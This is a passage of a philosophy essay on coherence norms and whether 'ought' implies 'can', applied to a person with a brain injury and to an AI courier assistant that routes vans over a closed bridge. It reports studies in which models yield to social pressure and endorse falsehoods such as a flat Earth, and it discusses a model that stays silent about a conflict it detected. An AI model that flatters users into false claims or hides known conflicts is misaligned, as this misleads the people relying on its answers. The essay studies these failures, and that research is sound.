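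Realistic standards can even be stricter than ideal ones. Carr imagines a thinker who jumps straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. An ideal thinker could make this inference, since the theorem follows from the axioms. We would still call it irrational in an ordinary person, because most of us can't tell such a leap from a lucky guess.

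### Dropping either belief

So far, "Rosa ought not to hold both beliefs" has hidden an ambiguity. Philosophers distinguish two forms of the requirement, where *B* stands for "you believe that":

- **Wide scope:** you ought not to (*B p* and *B* not-*p*).
- **Narrow scope:** if *B p*, then you ought not to *B* not-*p*.

In the wide-scope form, the "ought" applies to the combination of beliefs, and you can comply by dropping either one. Rosa can't drop "open", but she can drop "closed", so she can satisfy the requirement. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore gives no reason to think the requirement has lapsed. It would lapse only if she could drop neither belief.

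The narrow-scope form gives Rosa two requirements. Because she believes that the bridge is closed, she ought not to believe that it is open, and because she believes that it is open, she ought not to believe that it is closed. She can't comply with the first requirement, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" removes it. The second still applies because she can comply with it. She is therefore required to give up the belief that her evidence supports but not the one it doesn't support, which is a good reason to prefer the wide-scope form.

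Even with the requirement in that form, Rosa can become consistent only by ignoring the notice. The wide-scope requirement doesn't itself require her to ignore it, since it concerns only the combination, but a norm requiring her to follow her evidence forbids it. Because of her injury, she can satisfy either norm but not both.

Credences make the cost of consistency easier to see. Suppose that Rosa's evidence makes it 90% likely that the bridge is closed, but her injury fixes her credence that it is not closed at 0.6. She can still choose her evidence over coherence, or the reverse. If we measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better, we can calculate the score she should expect given her evidence:

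| Credences in "closed" and "not closed" | Coherent? | Available to Rosa? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes | No | 0.18 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | No | Yes | 0.43 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |

For example, the middle row scores 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 if the bridge is closed and 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97 if it is open. Weighting these scores by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.43. For any incoherent pair, some coherent pair is more accurate whatever the facts are, but every pair that is more accurate than 0.9 and 0.6 in both cases requires Rosa to change the credence she can't change.

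According to Melis, Wedgwood measures how irrational a way of thinking is by how inaccurate one should expect it to be, compared with the available alternatives. Because Rosa cannot drop one of her beliefs, her least irrational option by that measure is to stay incoherent, even though she is able to become coherent. Carr reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the best state people can achieve need not be the one that most resembles the ideal.

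### The cost of checking consistency

Some norms may be too demanding for everyone, not only for someone with Rosa's injury. Mizrahi describes how Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi use the principle against the norm that if something is true, you ought to believe it. Joining enough truths with "and" produces a truth too long for any human being to believe. Since nobody can believe it, nobody is required to, so the norm is false. Carr argues against the norm without using the principle. Suppose the bridge is closed and you are uncertain whether it is. The norm requires you to believe both of these truths. But once you are sure that the bridge is closed, your belief that you are uncertain is false.

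Being consistent looks like a more modest aim, but Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* that even checking for consistency can be out of reach. One method is to draw up a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. One proposition needs two lines, two propositions need four, and *n* independent propositions need 2ⁿ. For 138 propositions, a tiny fraction of what anyone believes, that comes to:

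2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. It would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

The calculation shows only that truth tables are a bad method, not that no finite thinker could check even a modest set of beliefs, or that nobody has an obligation to be consistent, as people often conclude. If the 138 propositions were unconnected simple facts, any combination of them could be true, so no search would be necessary. A search becomes necessary when someone also has beliefs that link them, such as that either the bridge is closed or the notice is a hoax. Even then, there are better methods than truth tables. Any set of beliefs built from "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten as a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether a list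 of conditions, each linking up to three simple claims with "or", can all be true together. Researchers have long known algorithms that solve 3-SAT in roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, where n is the number of simple claims. For 138 simple claims, that is about 10¹⁶ steps.

3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast way to solve a huge range of other problems. A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether 3-SAT has a fast method, which is equivalent to the question of whether P equals NP.

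Until recently, one could defend the usual conclusion with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as in 2^√n. So the time needed to check for consistency doesn't have to grow exponentially, even though the table does.

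Even with these results, checking consistency can be hard. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to use, and a result about how running time grows doesn't determine how long checking 138 claims would take. Beliefs that use "all" and "some" raise a harder problem, because logicians proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every set of such statements, whether it is consistent. This proof supports Cherniak's point better than the size of the table does, although many particular sets are still easy to check.

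Someone who cannot check their beliefs for consistency may still be able to have consistent beliefs. The norm forbids contradictory beliefs, and people with few and simple opinions may avoid them without ever running a test. A defender of Cherniak could answer that this is luck, and that having an ability in Vranas's sense includes knowing how to use it. That answer is plausible for a whole system of beliefs, because nobody knows how to guarantee that one is consistent. It is much less plausible for a direct contradiction, because comparing "the bridge is closed" with "the bridge is open" takes one step, however many other beliefs a person has.

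## What an AI system can do about its own contradictions

Rosa can see that her two beliefs about the bridge conflict, but her injury keeps her from giving one up. The courier firm's assistant has no injury, but whether it could have noticed that its route contradicted its answer, and changed the route, depends on what it can do without the people who build and run it.

### Whose abilities count

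The smallest step a language model can take is one pass through its network, which produces a single token. If the notice and a half-written route are both in its context, one pass can combine them. But a pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation.

A model can partly overcome this limit by reasoning in writing, for example by listing the roads on its route and checking each one against the notice. With tools and memory, it can also reread old notices, look at a live map or leave a note for later conversations. Developers can also retrain the model, which may remove a contradiction that nothing in a conversation could.

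Vranas's distinction between ability and opportunity helps to sort these out. Skill at reasoning in writing is an ability of the model, since it depends on the weights, but the operator decides whether the model has the opportunity to use it. When Pal and colleagues made models answer with a single letter, they took away that opportunity without reducing the models' skill. Knowing when to use a live map is also an ability, but the operator has to provide the map, just as a firm has to install the telephone on a dispatcher's desk.

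Other people retrain the model. Similarly, a surgeon might be able to repair Rosa's brain, but Rosa could not do it herself, even if she can ask for the operation. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar distinction. He tests deployed models by changing their prompts but leaves their pre-training alone, because he compares pre-training to a person's evolution and upbringing. He adds that this may change if models come to update their weights permanently while in use.

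Betz and Richardson built an early, borderline case of self-correction. Their small models had picked up contradictions from the simulated authors. The researchers prompted each model with a few sentences it already tended to accept, had it write out what followed from them, and trained it on the resulting texts. Over many rounds, the contradictions became much less severe and the model's beliefs stabilized. The model supplied the reasoning but couldn't have started the process, because the researchers chose the prompts and ran the training. Betz and Richardson left open whether large models could improve themselves in this way.

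### Noticing a contradiction

Tests of logical reasoning provide good evidence that a model can have an ability and fail to use it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes a test in which models wrote proofs for 300 problems. Each step of a proof claimed that one statement followed from up to five others, and a program checked whether it did. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded "A15" from "A16 or A15", which is invalid because "A16 or A15" can be true when A15 is false.

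Arkoudas and Batzoglou examined proofs by nine leading models and took one faulty step from each proof that had any, for a total of 928 steps. They then asked the model that had written each step whether the step's conclusion followed. Every model rejected all of its own faulty steps. The models' average difficulty ratings for these questions ranged from 1.15 to 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

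The models backed up their answers with counterexamples, so they weren't simply answering "no" every time, which would also have scored 100% because every step was faulty. The result still calls for caution because the researchers had already picked out the step to examine, and a model that is good at judging a given step may not be as good at finding which step to judge. In a separate task, models had to find the error themselves in 53 faulty proofs that they hadn't written. Gemini 3 Pro located 91% of the errors and GPT-5.2 only 64%.

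Models do much worse when nothing draws their attention to a contradiction. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a test in which openly available models received a chain of premises that included a contradictory one. To pass, a model had to notice the inconsistency instead of answering "True" or "False". Five small models trained to follow instructions scored zero. They usually followed the chain to its end and answered "True". (In classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is defensible, but nothing suggests that the models chose it for that reason.) Two larger models of the same kind almost always failed. Models trained to reason in writing noticed the contradiction more often, especially the larger ones, though none did so reliably.

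A model may also detect a conflict and not mention it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small to medium-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When they asked whether the two roles were compatible, 96% of the replies raised the conflict. But when they made ordinary requests, such as for advice on whether to bet a day's income on the horses, half of the replies mentioned no tension, and only 7% said that the two roles couldn't both be satisfied.

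The gap is partly due to the questions, since asking whether two roles are compatible suggests that they might not be. Conflicting instructions also differ from conflicting beliefs. Someone who follows one of two incompatible orders doesn't necessarily believe a contradiction, and may have good reason to continue the task. Still, the courier firm should want to know whether its assistant would say, if asked, that the route crosses a closed bridge. If it would, a dispatcher's question or a line in the firm's standing instructions might be enough to prevent the mistake.

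### Access to internal states

A model can find a contradiction between two sentences in its context by reading them, but to find a conflict between its internal states, it needs some way to detect those states.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can notice their own internal states by planting states that the researchers could identify. In one example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted the activations for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model reported one related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and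 strength, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as the model's answer, where it made no sense. The model later said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as one it had intended. So a model can sometimes tell its own words from words someone else inserted, but an edit to its activations can make it claim the inserted words.

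Simple questions can miss any access a model has to its own internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers simply asked a model whether they had injected a concept, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The injection affected the answer, but nobody could have noticed this from the model's replies because they would nearly always have been "no".

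Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models an easier way to report their internal states. They measured how strongly the true and the false answer were present in those states and labelled each measurement low, middle or high. They then showed the model 30 labelled examples, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new cases. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Each model also predicted its own states better than it predicted the other's. When the researchers injected a state encoding the false answer and left the text unchanged, Gemma rated that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%.

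They also looked for signs that Llama uses this kind of information. They counted internal conflict as high when both answers were strongly and about equally present. When told to treat the user as authoritative, Llama adopted the user's false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. If the false answer had just been stronger in the high-conflict cases, the rate should have risen under both instructions. The results fit the idea that Llama relies more on its instructions when its own states disagree. But the drop from 11% to 7% is small, and nobody has yet identified a mechanism that monitors the disagreement.

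### Reasons and pressure

To remove a contradiction, a system has to give up one of the conflicting claims, and its reason for choosing that one matters. If the dispatcher tells the assistant that the repairs finished at noon, the assistant has a reason to think the bridge is open, whereas "A real friend would tell me it's open" only makes it more awkward to keep saying that the bridge is closed. A dispatcher who keeps insisting may know something, but insistence alone is usually poor evidence.

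Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to get models to accept five falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They used a script of 20 challenges that applied a lot of pressure but offered almost no evidence. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust, some raised general doubts about what a model can know, and others exploited the model's earlier concessions or criticised its way of arguing. The researchers ran each conversation five times with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement about it in at least one run.

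Every model gave in at least once. The older models gave in to appeals to friendship and trust. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and gave in only after further argument. A typical argument was that all the model's information came from data it couldn't independently check, so it wasn't entitled to reject any particular claim.

The newer models also repaired contradictions during conversations. In transcripts that Sokol and colleagues published, GPT-5.2 offered to reason from a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation but refused to affirm it as a fact. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution was false, then withdrew the statement at the next demand, saying it contradicted overwhelming scientific consensus. In both cases the model kept the better-supported claim and dropped or limited the other, as a coherence norm and the evidence together require.

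Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five truths were not core beliefs for these models, because a core belief should survive even an argument that its holder can't answer. They observe that the models gave in only when they ran out of rebuttals. This may count against their having core beliefs, but it partly supports the idea that the newer models respond to reasons. Unlike an appeal to friendship, a general sceptical argument is at least the right kind of reason for changing a belief, but it is a bad reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4, since anyone should be more confident of the sum than of the sceptic's premises.

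The study doesn't show how often models give in, because it counts one failure in five runs the same as five failures. It also doesn't show how people would respond to the same script. The researchers excluded answers that a model explicitly framed as hypothetical, but the study still doesn't distinguish a change of belief from a polite or weary concession. In another test, they gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality, and it eventually put the probability that the Moon landings happened at 50%. They took this as a sign that it had no stable view of the world. But GPT-5.2 also gave in during some runs without the friendly personality, so it is unclear how much the personality contributed. The personality might also have changed only what the model was willing to say, as light training in character did for the models that Sturgeon and colleagues studied.

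Smaller models can yield to persuasion almost immediately. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models over several turns, and in the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of position changes came at the first attempt. A system that changes its answer this easily will often remove a contradiction when someone points it out, but only by adopting whatever the last speaker said.

Sokol and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by keeping the argument the same and varying the tone. The courier firm could add this to its test with true and false objections by telling the assistant that the repairs are finished, once in a friendly tone and once in a hostile one. If its answer depended on the tone, the assistant would be yielding to pressure.

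### Five versions of the bridge case

The assistant's position depends on how the firm builds and uses the assistant. The table is based on the assumptions that a system can have beliefs without being conscious and that fine-tuning for truthfulness can make its beliefs subject to coherence norms.

| Version | Does it have beliefs about the bridge? | Does a coherence norm apply? | Can it comply? | Who is open to criticism? | Does the verdict depend on "ought" implying "can"? |
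|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A purely pre-trained model | Doubtful | Probably not | Not reliably, unless someone trains it further | The firm, if it relied on the model. Otherwise no one | No |
| A chat model that contradicts itself in separate conversations | Probably, in each conversation | Within each conversation. Between them only if one believer spans both | Within a conversation, yes. Between them, no | Usually the firm or the developer | Yes, if one believer spans both |
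| A chat model with both claims in one context | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the model is capable enough | The system. Its makers, if it never notices such conflicts | Yes, on whether a general ability is enough |
| An agent with memory that someone has told about the contradiction | Probably | Yes, including norms on changing beliefs | Yes, if it can find and use its notes | The system at first. Its makers, if it can't learn | Yes, once it keeps failing |
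| A model whose belief someone edited from outside | Unclear for the edited claim | Yes, if the edit produced a belief | Only by ignoring the notice, though it can report the conflict | Whoever made the edit. The system only if it could have reported the conflict | Yes |

Suppose the firm gives a purely pre-trained model the notice and the openings of two emails. The model completes one by saying that the bridge is closed and the other by directing a van across it. If Hofweber and colleagues are right about pre-trained models, the model has no beliefs here, so it has no norm to break. Even if some of its states aim at accuracy, it would be hard to show that these two emails express its own view of the bridge. The firm has chosen the wrong tool, unless it was only experimenting, in which case nobody has done anything wrong.

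When the conversations are separate and only the first received the notice, the route planned in the second was reasonable given the information available there. If both received it, the planning in the second ignored available evidence, and would be just as open to criticism if the first conversation had never taken place. A contradiction *between* the conversations belongs to a single believer only if that believer spans both, such as the model or its character. Such a believer couldn't compare its two claims, because no information passes between the conversations. Its beliefs would still be incoherent by an ideal standard. But in the sense of "ought" used for advice or blame, it isn't true that the believer ought to have resolved the contradiction, unless it was responsible for being unable to. It wasn't, because the firm or the developer left out the shared notes.

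The bridge case as first described is clearest when both requests come in one conversation, because the assistant can then easily compare its route with its answer. The experiment with proofs suggests that a capable model has the *general* ability to reject such a mistake. It does not show whether the model has the *specific* ability to do so during a complicated task, which is where the errors occurred. If "ought" requires a specific ability, the assistant may have an excuse. But that standard would also excuse a busy human dispatcher who overlooks a closure and sees the mistake as soon as someone mentions it. People criticise such a dispatcher, so a general ability seems to be enough for ordinary criticism. A small model that never notices contradictory premises lacks even the general ability, and the criticism should go to whoever chose it to direct the vans.

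An agent with memory has the fewest excuses. Suppose that a dispatcher points out the contradiction, and the agent corrects the route and saves a note to check for closures before planning. A week later another bridge closes, the agent reads its note, and it still sends a van across. It had the evidence, a warning and a method. (If the firm's software never retrieved the note, the agent lacked an opportunity, and the software is at fault.)

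If this goes on for months, the agent starts to resemble the driver who keeps driving drunk. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, it is then incompetent and therefore not accountable. His account has no category for a system that is competent but cannot be reformed.

Fleig-Goldstein holds that when a system can't correct itself, humans have to judge its incompetence and step in, and that it may lose privileges as a precaution rather than as a punishment. People can then be criticized if they fail to step in. For example, a firm that kept using the agent after watching fifty vans arrive at closed bridges would have little excuse.

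In the last version, engineers edit the model's weights so that it treats the bridge as open, and then the closure notice arrives. The experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit may change one answer and little else. If so, it is doubtful that the model believes the edited claim. If the edit does produce a belief that nothing in a conversation can remove, the model is in Rosa's position. The experiment with "bread" suggests that the model may also be unable to tell that the belief came from outside.

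But a person or an AI system that can't remove a contradiction may still be able to manage it. Rosa could tape a reminder to her desk never to send vans over the bridge, however sure she feels that it is open. The model could tell the dispatcher that the notice conflicts with what it would otherwise assume, and suggest phoning ahead. If it could do this but sends the van across without mentioning the conflict, it can be criticized for its silence, though not for having the contradictory beliefs, which are the engineers' responsibility.

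### Would inability excuse every badly built system?

If a system is less open to criticism when it can do less about its contradictions, a developer could seem to protect its products from criticism by building them badly.

The excuse protects only the system, though, and only from some complaints. Its routes are still wrong, and it may still be defective. The developer had choices that the system lacked, such as testing it on cases involving closed roads, adding a step that checks each route against the notices, or warning customers not to use it for planning. The developer had an obligation while it could still meet that obligation, like Vranas's student on the night before her deadline.

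This kind of excuse also has a drawback. Fleig-Goldstein points out that a driver who pleads incompetence may avoid the fine but lose the licence. Similarly, a developer that argues its assistant couldn't have noticed the contradiction gives the firm a good reason to stop letting the assistant plan routes.

The charge of irrationality doesn't simply move from the assistant to its developer, because a developer can be careless or dishonest without having contradictory beliefs. The developer might also have a good excuse if it tested carefully and disclosed the remaining risk, since nobody knows how to build a language model that never contradicts itself. In that case, no one would be to blame for the firm's defective assistant, just as sometimes no one is to blame for a defective bridge.

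### Can a deterministic system ever do otherwise?

Another objection is that the assistant could never have chosen a different route. The same weights and the same text yield the same probabilities, and if the software always picks the most likely token, they yield the same route every time. Picking tokens at random wouldn't give the assistant a choice, because it doesn't control which token is picked. If "ought" implies "can", and the assistant can only do what it does, then it never violates an obligation.

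If this argument works, it also applies to people. A person's brain may be deterministic or partly random, and neither would give the person the control the objection requires. Some philosophers accept this conclusion about people. Those who reject it need a sense of "can" that is compatible with determinism, and then have to explain why that sense shouldn't apply to the assistant.

We ordinarily use "can" in such a sense. A chess program can castle even when its calculations lead it to move a pawn instead, because it would castle in other positions where that was the better move. Vranas's ability and opportunity work the same way, since a person can have both and not act on them. To find out whether the assistant can avoid closed bridges, the firm should vary the closures, the addresses and the wording, and see whether the routes change when they should, rather than rerun the identical conversation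 many times, which would only repeat one event.

This standard should require an ability to work across a reasonable range of situations, including ones where nobody gives a hint. If the assistant avoided a closed bridge only when the request contained the exact words "check for contradictions", it would be generous to say that it could have done so without them. Deciding how wide the range must be takes judgement, whether we are assessing a dispatcher or a machine, and determinism doesn't make the decision any harder.
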